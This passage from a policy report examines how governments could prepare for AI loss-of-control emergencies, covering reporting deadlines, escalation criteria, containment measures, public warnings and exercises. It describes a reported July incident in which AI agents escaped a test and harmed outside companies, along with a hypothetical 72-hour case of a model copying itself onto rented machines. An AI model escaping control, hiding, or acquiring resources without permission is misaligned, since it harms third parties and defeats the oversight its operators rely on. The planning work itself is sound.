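| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| European Union code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European Union code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

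These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't speed up discovery. If the FBI told OpenAI on 18 July, a 15-day limit would have expired on 2 August, more than three weeks after the agents first tried to get out. OpenAI went public within about three days of the call. Even a company that acts that quickly, well within California's general deadline, could leave its victims without any warning during the attack.

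A reporting law also leaves open what the recipient of a report should do. An official who receives one on a Saturday night needs to know whom to call, what to ask the company and what to order. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) comes closer to a response plan. It proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours and that the agency then coordinate containment and help change the developer's security procedures. This would work only if the agency had staff on duty and the power to act.

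### Declaring an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks have no common threshold either. Without one, officials will argue about whether an incident warrants an emergency response while the situation gets worse.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It names seven signs to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and attempts to acquire resources without permission. Level 0 is normal operation, and there are five warning levels above it:

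- **Level 1:** the signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more signs appear in one case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm occurs.
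- **Level 5:** control has failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale.

The scale is useful for following a trend over months, but hard to apply to a single event. The July escape began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed outside companies, which suggests Level 4. The institute does not make clear whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or just one. It also left specific countermeasures to later publications, so a duty officer who settled on Level 4 would still not know which ones to take.

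In April 2026, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposed criteria for this narrower decision. Officials would first check that AI helped cause the incident and that no exclusion applies, such as the one for military use. Three kinds of incident would then go straight to the international level, even before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. For all other incidents, officials would check whether the incident is part of a wider pattern, rate the harm on a five-level scale, and consider whether containing it would take several countries.

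Under these criteria, the July escape would probably have been escalated to the international level as soon as someone recognised it. This improves on a scale based on how common the signs are, because a single escape can be an emergency. But the immediate triggers could also produce many alarms. A chatbot that explains some hazardous chemistry to a student has arguably helped with a chemical weapon, so the criteria should specify a minimum level of assistance.

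Defining an incident creates a similar problem. Apollo Research (2025) compares the definition to a company's rules for cyberattacks. Staff miss attacks if the rules are too narrow, waste time on harmless events if the rules are too broad, and give the attacker more time if the rules are too complicated to apply quickly.

An example shows the trade-off between acting on false alarms and acting too late. Suppose a government receives 21 reports of escaped models in a year, and only one is real. Each unnecessary shutdown costs $10 million. The real escape has done $20 million of damage when the report arrives, and the damage keeps doubling until someone acts. Officials can act at once, wait 12 hours for a quick check that rules out 15 of the 20 false reports, or wait 24 hours for a full check that rules out all of them. The table shows the total cost of each option for the year.

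| Damage doubles every | Act at once | Wait 12 hours | Wait 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $220 million | $78 million | $40 million |
| 6 hours | $220 million | $130 million | $320 million |
| 3 hours | $220 million | $370 million | $5.1 billion |

The best rule depends on how fast the damage grows, which officials are unlikely to know in the first hour. They can reduce this problem by making the first step cheap. If briefly limiting a customer's network access stopped the damage and cost only $1 million when it proved unnecessary, acting at once would cost $40 million a year, which is no more than any figure in the table.

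Companies and officials should agree in advance on the threshold for starting their response plans. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, recommended this for cyberattacks, where companies hold much of the evidence and both sides have to start their plans at the same time.

### Who leads

A government can assign the response to its cyber agency, its AI institute, its emergency management agency or the head of government's office. The cyber agency has people on call but may know little about AI models. The AI institute has that expertise but usually can't give orders. The head of government's office can direct every department but may have no technical staff. One workable arrangement is for a minister to lead from that office, with a technical adviser named in advance and a deputy for each.

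China has gone furthest in giving AI emergencies a place in its national system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness.
2. Monitoring and early warning.
3. Response and rescue.
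4. Recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. They advise companies that provide AI services, and they set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules still mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that much of the technical detail is missing. A place on the national list determines which system will handle an AI emergency, but it does not show that anyone in China has worked out how to contain an escaped model.

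Australia is debating whether to write a separate plan for AI emergencies. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, argues that officials would probably fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents. Those arrangements cover attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. If an AI system guides someone through making a biological weapon, no computer system has been breached, and the cyber plan would call in the wrong people.

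Grundy and Sadler campaign for better planning against large risks, and their argument is stronger for some scenarios than others. The July escape was clearly a cyber incident, and a cyber agency could reasonably have led the response. Australia could add AI annexes to its cyber and biological plans, which would cost less than a new system, but it would still have to name a leader for incidents that fit neither plan. Grundy and Sadler's most practical advice applies to either approach. AI developers and data centre operators don't know the country's emergency managers, and they should meet before a crisis.

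### Legal powers and their limits

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) concluded that the British government lacked the powers to respond to an AI-enabled disaster. Its report made 34 proposals, according to TIME. These would give officials the power to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to a model in an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, warned that ministers relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything".

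Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, might fill part of the gap. It lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, if existing laws are not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Lawyers could argue for days about whether a model that has copied itself but not yet hurt anyone poses such a threat. A specific power would remove that doubt. Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal "kill switch" for rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed by a group of MPs led by Alex Sobel, that would let the government shut down data centres when an AI system poses a catastrophic risk.

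Most leading AI developers are American, and British law cannot give ministers control of computers abroad. Britain can restrict what a model does for British users and order British data centres to act, but it needs foreign help with everything else. Grundy and Sadler identify a related gap in Australia, whose critical infrastructure law does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk.

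Emergency powers also need limits. Chatham House recommends that they come into force automatically and only under conditions defined in advance, with judicial limits and strict transparency. Automatic activation prevents delay, but a false alarm could trigger powers that nobody needs. A safer version would make the powers available automatically and still require a named person to decide on each use.

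A law on emergency powers could include the limits that a citizens' assembly might set in advance, such as automatic expiry, two technical opinions and publication of the reasons. It could also forbid officials from using the powers against reporting, protest or political opposition, and require compensation for customers who lose service by mistake. To guard against a seizure of power, someone the head of government cannot dismiss, such as a senior judge, should be able to refuse a request to use the powers.

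Even a lawful order can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor raise in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Officials should therefore keep a list of the hospitals and other essential services that rely on each major model, and agree with them beforehand on how they would manage without that model.

### Containment

Gruetzemacher gives the most detailed account of how to contain a loss of control. He separates accidents, in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. He divides each into three classes by how much infrastructure the authorities would have to restrict.

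| Class | Accident | System working against its operators |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious effect on infrastructure | Automatic off switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdown by regulators, and splitting up the national network | Cutting networks and denying the system computing power |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdown in several countries | Shutting down power and industry despite catastrophic side effects |

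For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. Stock exchanges already use them to stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a reading passes a safety limit. A circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails, and staff should be able to reset it quickly after a false alarm. For adversarial cases, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps. Each step requires authorisation from a more senior person than the last and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

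The distinction is sensible, but officials may not be able to use it in the first hours, because they would have to know whether the system is working against them. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. Isolating the affected machines is a reasonable first step in either case because it is reversible.

His rule for moving up a class is less convincing. He suggests that a severe measure is justified once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measure would cause. Officials should instead compare the cost of the measure with the harm it is likely to prevent, because a shutdown cannot undo damage already done. Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 billion and have a 50% chance of preventing $10 billion of future damage. Its expected benefit is $5 billion, so it is worth ordering even if the system has done no harm yet.

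Vermeer concluded in a RAND paper of November 2025 that existing technical tools are unlikely to work against a rogue AI once it has spread around the world. He considered specialised AI programs that would hunt it down or compete with it for computing power, but these are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. This is a strong reason to act early, and it supports Gruetzemacher's advice that developers build their own circuit breakers, since developers are probably the only people who can stop an adversarial system before the authorities have to restrict infrastructure.

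### Warning the public

Sociologists who study disasters have found for decades that mass panic is rare, but officials sometimes keep quiet about a danger because they fear it will cause panic. Lee Clarke reviewed the evidence in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and concluded that people in danger usually behave sensibly and often help strangers. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) found the same pattern in survivors' accounts of the 2005 London bombings.

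This evidence comes mostly from disasters that people could see. A loss of control might be invisible, and people can do damage without panicking. If the government announces that an AI system may have entered the banks' computers, each customer could reasonably withdraw money, and the banks may run out of cash. Before such an announcement, the plan should have the central bank ready to explain what it will guarantee.

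Hawaii's false missile alert shows the danger of planning how to send a warning but not how to correct it. On 13 January 2018, a state employee sent a message to phones across Hawaii saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The Federal Communications Commission found that the employee had mistaken an exercise for a real attack, that one person could send the alert without a colleague's approval, and that the state agency had no procedure for withdrawing it. The governor learned within minutes that the alert was false, but later said he could not immediately post a correction on Twitter because he did not know his password.

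Murthy and colleagues (2019), of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, analysed tweets about Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018. During the 38 minutes before officials corrected the alert, many people passed it on and tried to verify it. Afterwards, people complained that they had not known what to do, and some said they no longer trusted the authorities. An AI warning should therefore include an instruction people can follow, such as "Do not use this service until noon tomorrow", and the time of the next update. Officials should write the correction at the same time as the warning and require two people to approve each.

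Fakes make emergency response harder. In an AI crisis, a convincing fake video of a minister might circulate before the minister has spoken. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute's security centre has warned that people are using AI after terrorist attacks and other crises to spread conspiracy theories and incite violence. The centre's researchers want the British government to adopt clear protocols for responding.

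The best defence against fake emergency instructions is a channel that people know before the crisis. A government could announce that it will publish all emergency instructions on one web page and have national radio read them out at set times. People could then ignore a video whose instructions appear in neither place. Radio matters because an AI incident might disable phones or the internet, or make people doubt what they see there.

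Officials also have to decide what information to withhold. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends that they settle this in advance, link any secrecy to a specific risk and let someone review the secrecy later. A government can say that a model has escaped and which services to avoid without explaining how it got out.

### Cooperation abroad

A model can run in several countries at once, so the plan needs a way to reach foreign officials at any hour. Chatham House recommends private channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* adds that technical experts should exchange limited evidence before any government publicly blames another. Otherwise, a country might treat an accident at a foreign company as an attack.

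Technical help could come from the existing network of national AI institutes. Chatham House thinks allied countries could set up joint rapid-response teams within this network, because the institutes already test models together. This would be quicker than creating a new organisation. However, China would probably stay outside an allied team, and copies of a model might well be running in China. The Center for AI Safety proposes that countries build matching off switches, so that no country has to disarm alone.

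Chatham House's most distinctive proposal is to draft agreements before a crisis creates the political will to sign them. Governments would agree on the scope, main obligations and wording, and leave the hardest disputes about enforcement for later. Each agreement would have separate parts, so that countries could activate the part on biological weapons, for example, without the one on financial markets. Existing bodies would do as much of the monitoring as possible, because a new one would take too long to set up.

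Chatham House's precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American-led negotiators had a full draft ready years before there was enough support for it. This shows that a draft can be prepared early and used once support exists. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, since no sudden crisis forced the agreement and it took effect only in 2019. Negotiators were also amending a successful treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and AI has no equivalent.

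Nuclear accidents are a closer parallel. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on what countries should tell one another after a release of radiation. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a binding convention on early notification that drew on those guidelines. A draft agreement on AI incidents could start with the same duty to tell other countries quickly, because governments are more likely to accept that than foreign inspectors. But the convention came too late to help during Chernobyl, so countries should practise using the draft before it binds them.

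### Recovery

Plans for AI emergencies tend to neglect recovery. Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under detection, escalation and containment, and the last of CLTR's four aims is response. China's system does include a recovery phase.

Lifting the restrictions may be the most dangerous part of the response. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must neutralise the threat first, because a contained system could start up again once its computers are back online. He suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. He also considers replacing the affected equipment, which would almost certainly remove the threat but would be enormously expensive. Each day of checking prolongs the harm from the shutdown, so the plan should state what evidence is enough to reopen a service and which services take priority. Water and hospitals, for example, could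 return before less urgent services, under close watch.

Governments also need to decide beforehand who will pay. A cloud company will cut off a customer more readily if it knows the state will cover its losses from a false alarm. If the alarm is real, the developer should pay, to limit moral hazard.

Gruetzemacher adds that a good recovery leaves society free to change its approach later. A government might restore the power supply within a week and still recover badly if it kept its emergency powers permanently, or if every service came to depend on the one company whose systems had survived. An independent inquiry should start while records and memories are fresh, and its members should have taken no part in the response.

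### The first 72 hours of an escape

The following hypothetical case shows how the gaps combine. An American developer's unreleased model is running on rented computers in Britain without the developer's knowledge. Britain has the same powers it had at the time of CLTR's report. Hour 0 is a Saturday morning.

| Hour | What happens | Who decides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A British cloud company sees that a new customer has rented hundreds of machines with stolen payment details | The company's fraud team | A duty to consider whether an AI system is involved |
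| 10 | Engineers find a large AI model on the machines | The company's managers | A government number that someone answers at weekends |
| 16 | The American developer confirms that the model is its own | The developer's executives | A duty to tell the British government |
| 24 | A worried employee of the developer calls the AI Security Institute, and officials meet | Nobody has clear authority | A named leader and a threshold for an emergency |
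| 30 | The first cloud company cuts off the customer, but a second one with more copies asks for a legal order | Ministers and their lawyers | A clear power to order the disconnection |
| 44 | Investigators trace further copies to a third country | That country's government | An agreed channel and a contact |
| 52 | The story leaks, and a fake video shows a minister telling people to switch off their electricity | Press officers | A prepared message and a channel that people trust |
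| 72 | All the known copies are offline | Ministers | A test for deciding that the crisis is over |

Everyone in this case behaves reasonably. The fraud team interprets what it sees as fraud, the developer checks the facts before it calls anyone, and the second cloud company hesitates because a hospital uses the same machines. The developer may also have broken no reporting rule. If it sees no imminent risk to life, California allows it 15 days to report. New York's 72-hour limit would run from hour 16, when the developer learned of the escape, to hour 88.

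With a plan, the cloud company would call a staffed hotline at hour 10. The duty officer would ask it to immediately limit the customer's network access and would alert two technical teams. If both teams confirmed the escape by hour 16, a named official could order every British data centre with a copy to disconnect it by hour 18. The hospital would already have moved to its backup system. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, acting at hour 18 instead of hour 30 would leave a quarter as many copies to find. Officials would contact the third country the same day and publish a statement before the story leaked.

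Even then, the third country might refuse to help or deny that the copies existed. Investigators could not prove that they had found every copy. At hour 72, ministers would have to either keep restrictions that hurt businesses and patients or lift them while a copy might still be running. A plan can specify who decides and what evidence they should see, but either decision would still be risky.

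## Why governments underprepare, and how to test and maintain a plan

An emergency plan is of little use unless someone pays for the staff and equipment, tests the plan and keeps it up to date. Governments often neglect this work, even for disasters they know well. Misjudging rare risks explains some of the neglect, but ministers and officials also have practical reasons to put off preparation.

### What voters reward

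Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters. They compared results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 in about 3,000 counties with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county over the three years before the vote. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness included flood defences and contingency planning for earthquakes. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year and disaster damage.

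Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote there. Spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $7 estimate has a wide margin of error, from $1.60 to $13. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

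Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, so impatience does not fully explain their response. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris, perhaps because they notice a cheque more than a public service.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results do not reveal what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that when people had to choose, 69% preferred prevention (which included preparedness) and 20% preferred relief. Most wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on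 disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

Both studies can be right. Someone who favours flood defences may never learn which politician funded them, whereas relief arrives just after a disaster, when journalists are covering it. Politicians also misjudge the public. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials who believe this may not publicise their preparations, so voters don't know to reward them.

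These studies covered weather and disease. Preparations for an AI catastrophe would probably be even harder to notice than measures such as levees, because few voters will ever hear about a duty officer who knows how to reach a data centre at night.

### Short terms and unclear responsibility

Ministers pay for catastrophe preparations from their own budgets, but any benefit will probably go to a successor. Even if the annual risk of a global catastrophe is 1 in 450, as the AI experts' 2026 forecasts for rapid progress imply, a minister who serves for two years has a 99.6% chance of leaving before one happens.

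Departments can also easily put off work that might be another department's job. In March 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that it was unclear which departments were responsible for which areas of national security policy. The science and technology department, which runs the AI Security Institute, had declined to send a minister to give evidence. The committee asked the government to publish the names of the ministers responsible. The government replied that it had internally assigned a lead department to each objective, but it did not offer to publish the ministers' names.

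### When success looks like waste

The year-2000 computer problem shows how successful prevention can make a danger look imaginary. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

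Some of the money was probably wasted. Italy and several other countries started late, spent much less and also had few serious failures, though they could use software that others had already repaired. But the fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them were falsely reassured about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

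Engineers fixing the Y2K bug could set a test computer's clock forward and watch unrepaired software fail, but nobody can run a second copy of the world without AI safeguards to see what happens. The nearest substitute is a public record of near misses that explains what each safeguard stopped and how much harm it probably prevented.

### What companies know

AI developers have much of the information planners need, but they have been sharing less of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Secrecy can protect customers and keep dangerous details from attackers, but it also leaves officials planning for systems they do not understand.

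Competition discourages companies from acting on the risks they know about. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes developers relaxing their safeguards as they compete. Its main example is Anthropic's February policy, which weakened the company's commitment to delay dangerous models. A government therefore can't assume that companies will fill the gaps in its own plans.

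### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, concludes that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Yet before the pandemic, Britain had a lead department for pandemic planning, a written strategy and national exercises, and pandemics held the top place on its risk register. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked it second in the world for preparedness.

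The British government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was built around influenza. Officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, found that the strategy gave too little thought to prevention, or to the economic and social effects of the response. Britain had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly. Advisers were prone to groupthink, and ministers did not challenge them enough.

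The UK government rehearsed for a pandemic in October 2016, and the rehearsal went badly. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* describes how, over three days, more than 950 people from ministries, the health service, local emergency planning groups and six prisons responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario began in week seven of the pandemic, before a vaccine was available. The disease would affect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants worked from their usual offices where possible and communicated by phone and email, while ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

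Public Health England listed 22 lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of all the plans, and some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Other arrangements were known only to people who had worked on the 2009 pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care services could take them. Participants in the exercise also made decisions about issues such as mass burial without evidence of how the public would react.

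Because the exercise started in week seven, players practised treating the sick and keeping services running but skipped the early weeks, when officials might have contained the disease. It was therefore unlikely to expose the lack of a system for testing and tracing.

The follow-up was weaker than the exercise. Public Health England's report, dated nine months later, only suggested that organisations review the lessons and consider whether to do anything more. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* says that by 2019 the work was two years behind schedule, and that preparations for a no-deal Brexit delayed it further. When COVID-19 struck, Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 recommendations, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*. The unfinished work included fitting protective equipment to staff and expanding social care.

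Local authorities were among those who most needed the lessons, but the inquiry heard that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from them, as Peters reports in *Lloyd*, an article in the trade magazine The MJ. The exercise still did some good, because officials drafted emergency legislation afterwards and the government drew on the draft for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

### What Britain has changed

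British officials now plan for all five routes by which a disease can spread. In autumn 2025, they ran Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest pandemic exercise, and used its first findings in a new pandemic strategy. The government published the strategy in March 2026, though it had aimed to do so the previous autumn.

The table compares some of the inquiry's recommendations with what the government has done. The recommendations come from Hallett's report, a summary by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), and Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The government's responses come from an update by the UK government (2025) and a Cabinet Office report of July 2026.

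| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| One ministerial committee, chaired by the prime minister or a deputy | The government set up the committee in July 2024 under another senior minister |
| A national pandemic exercise at least every three years | Pegasus took place in 2025, and the government proposed a large national exercise on some risk every year from 2026 to 2030 |
| Findings within three months of an exercise, and an action plan within six | The government allows up to 12 months for a public report, and aimed to publish the one on Pegasus in winter 2026 |
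| One online archive of plans and exercise reports | Officials were still testing options in mid-2025 |
| An independent statutory body | The government refused and chose panels of outside experts |

These are improvements, but the slow reporting would be a serious weakness in AI planning, because a report published a year after an exercise would describe decisions about models that companies had since replaced.

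### How far the comparison with AI holds

The British case illustrates how institutions fail. Officials prepared for the version of the disaster they knew best, and AI planners could do the same by treating every AI crisis as a cyberattack. People at home and abroad trusted the plan because it existed. The government then moved the staff who should have been repairing it to a more urgent political problem, which could also happen to an AI plan in any war or recession.

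Britain's experience with pandemics is a poorer guide to the response itself. Pandemics recur, so even a sceptical finance minister expects another one, but informed people disagree about whether a loss of control over AI will ever happen. Britain also had a national health service to expand, whereas in an AI crisis the government would depend on equipment and expertise that belong to companies, many of them foreign. The crisis could also move at a different pace, since an escaped model might spread in hours.

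Another influenza pandemic is still likely, and some of the preparations for one will help against other diseases, so Britain's experience doesn't show that planners should ignore the most familiar danger. Britain's strategy failed because officials could not adapt it when a different virus arrived.

### How to design an exercise

A tabletop exercise takes a few hours and is a cheap way to find out whether people understand their roles and powers. A command-post exercise, such as Cygnus, costs more, but because players stay at their own desks and have to contact one another, it also reveals wrong phone numbers and missing deputies.

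The organisers should begin with an aim that the players could fail to achieve, such as showing that the government can disconnect an escaped model from a data centre within six hours on a Sunday. "Improve awareness of AI risks" is useless as an aim because nobody could fail it.

The players in an exercise should be the people who would carry out the plan in an emergency, including the data centre's night staff, the developer's security team and the officials who cover for absent ministers. They need training in the plan beforehand, because otherwise the exercise will mostly show that they don't know it. They should not see the scenario in advance.

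During the exercise, controllers feed in new information, known as injects, which forces players to reconsider. The following timetable is invented.

| Time | New information | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A cloud company reports a suspicious customer | How long it takes to reach someone who understands AI models |
| 10:30 | One technical team confirms an escape and another disagrees | Who decides, and on what evidence |
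| 12:00 | A hospital turns out to use the same machines | Whether anyone has a list of essential users |
| 13:30 | The minister in charge cannot be reached | Whether the deputy knows what they may authorise |
| 15:00 | The developer says it was a false alarm | Whether officials check this, and how fast they can restore service |

Observers from outside the participating organisations should record each decision, when it was made and why, because players' memories are unreliable, especially once they know how the exercise ended. Afterwards, every lesson needs a named owner, a budget and a deadline. Officials should mark a lesson as resolved only after players have repeated the part that went wrong and got it right.

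A bad exercise is usually easy to recognise. The scenario fits the existing plan, senior people send their assistants, and the controllers stop before anyone has to make a painful choice. The report then praises good teamwork and recommends better communication. If the same lesson appears in the next report, the organisation is not learning from its exercises. Cygnus avoided several of these faults, since ministers took part and the conclusion was unwelcome, but no one was made responsible for fixing the problems it exposed.

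### AI exercises so far

The first American government exercise on an AI incident took place in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia working on how to pass information between companies and the government. CISA, the cyber agency in charge, kept the scenario secret but said it reflected current threats. It held another exercise that autumn, used both to write a guide to sharing information about AI incidents, and published the guide in January 2025.

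That guide is more than many exercises produce. But players who rehearse current threats do not learn how to handle a far more capable system. Companies also find it easier to promise information in a friendly meeting than to hand it over when their lawyers are worried about liability.

The US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise in April 2026, with executives from more than a dozen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), the Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated cyber defences. The advice may help the Army buy better equipment, but some of the advisers sell that equipment.

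Researchers have rehearsed more extreme crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, from a RAND series in which players act as the American president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to an acute crisis involving advanced AI. Repeating a scenario is sensible because one persuasive player can determine a group's decision. The format tests strategy better than it tests an emergency plan, since players can recommend a shutdown without finding out whether any agency could carry it out.

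Players in another game, Intelligence Rising, run rival governments and companies as AI advances. In 2024, its organisers reported that across 43 games over four years, races between players tended to destabilise the simulated world, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The organisers wrote the game's rules, so their observations do not show how real leaders would behave. But they do suggest that an exercise should include rivals with their own aims, because a national team playing alone does not have to worry about being overtaken.

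### Rehearsing the political aftermath

AI companies are also planning for a catastrophe, partly to protect themselves. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn against them afterward. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

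According to Curi, the executives are mainly racing to educate members of Congress. They do not expect regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. They assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly and would run into difficulties, partly because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download many models.

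OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold preparedness exercises to prepare for a range of possible scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement leaves the purpose of the exercises unclear, because it could describe a team practising how to shut down a model or one practising what to tell Congress.

Rehearsing harm reduction should leave a company able to detect an escape sooner, stop the model and warn the victims, while rehearsing political defence leaves it with briefings, allies and draft laws. Any company facing a scandal would prepare for hostile questions, and doing so is not sinister. Some of this political preparation could even help the public, since legislators who understand AI are less likely to pass a useless law in a panic.

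The companies that caused a disaster could also have the only detailed proposals ready when Congress wants to act. Legislators can guard against this by commissioning their own drafts from people with no stake in the companies. Outsiders can also ask a company who attended its last exercise and what it changed afterwards. If most of those attending were lobbyists and press officers, and no engineer has since altered a system, the company was practising how to defend itself.

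### Independent review

Outside reviewers can find faults that officials have stopped noticing or would prefer not to mention. When the British government refused to create the statutory body that Hallett wanted, it promised that panels with outside chairs would examine plans for each of the gravest risks in turn, starting in April 2026. The UK Resilience Academy was to convene the panels. In reply to a parliamentary question that April about which plans the academy had scrutinised, *UK Resilience Academy* (Jarvis, 2026) named only a pilot from December 2025. In July, the Cabinet Office was still preparing to launch the full programme.

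The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy was unsure how effective this scrutiny would be, and whether it would cover attacks that use new technologies. Another weakness is that the Cabinet Office can delay the panels or stop convening them without anyone's consent, whereas ministers would need Parliament's consent to abolish a body created by law.

### Duties, budgets and revision dates

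A legal duty makes it harder to drop preparation when something more urgent comes up, but only if somebody enforces it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act requires local councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess risks and maintain plans, yet some organisations still had plans missing when they took part in Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic flu exercise. The act's planning duties also fall mostly on local bodies, although ministries would lead the response to an AI crisis. The government is now reviewing the act.

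American nuclear regulation has stronger enforcement. Nuclear plant operators must hold a full exercise with state and local authorities every two years, and federal officials evaluate it. If the regulator finds emergency preparedness inadequate and the problems remain after four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down. Under a similar rule for AI, permission to run the most capable models would depend on passing a containment exercise. This would require a licensing system, which many people oppose for other reasons.

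Ring-fencing money for preparedness, so that officials may spend it on nothing else, keeps it from being diverted to the next emergency. In Healy and Malhotra's data, American spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.59 a person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, apparently because attention had moved to terrorism. Ring-fencing might have prevented this drop.

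A government can more easily meet a spending target without changing what it does. Britain plans to spend 1.5% of GDP on resilience and security by 2027, and the Joint Committee warned that reaching this figure would be a limited achievement if the government spent the money only on what it had already planned. Ring-fencing can also waste money if a risk shrinks, so a legislature should set an end date for the fund and review what it has paid for before renewing it.

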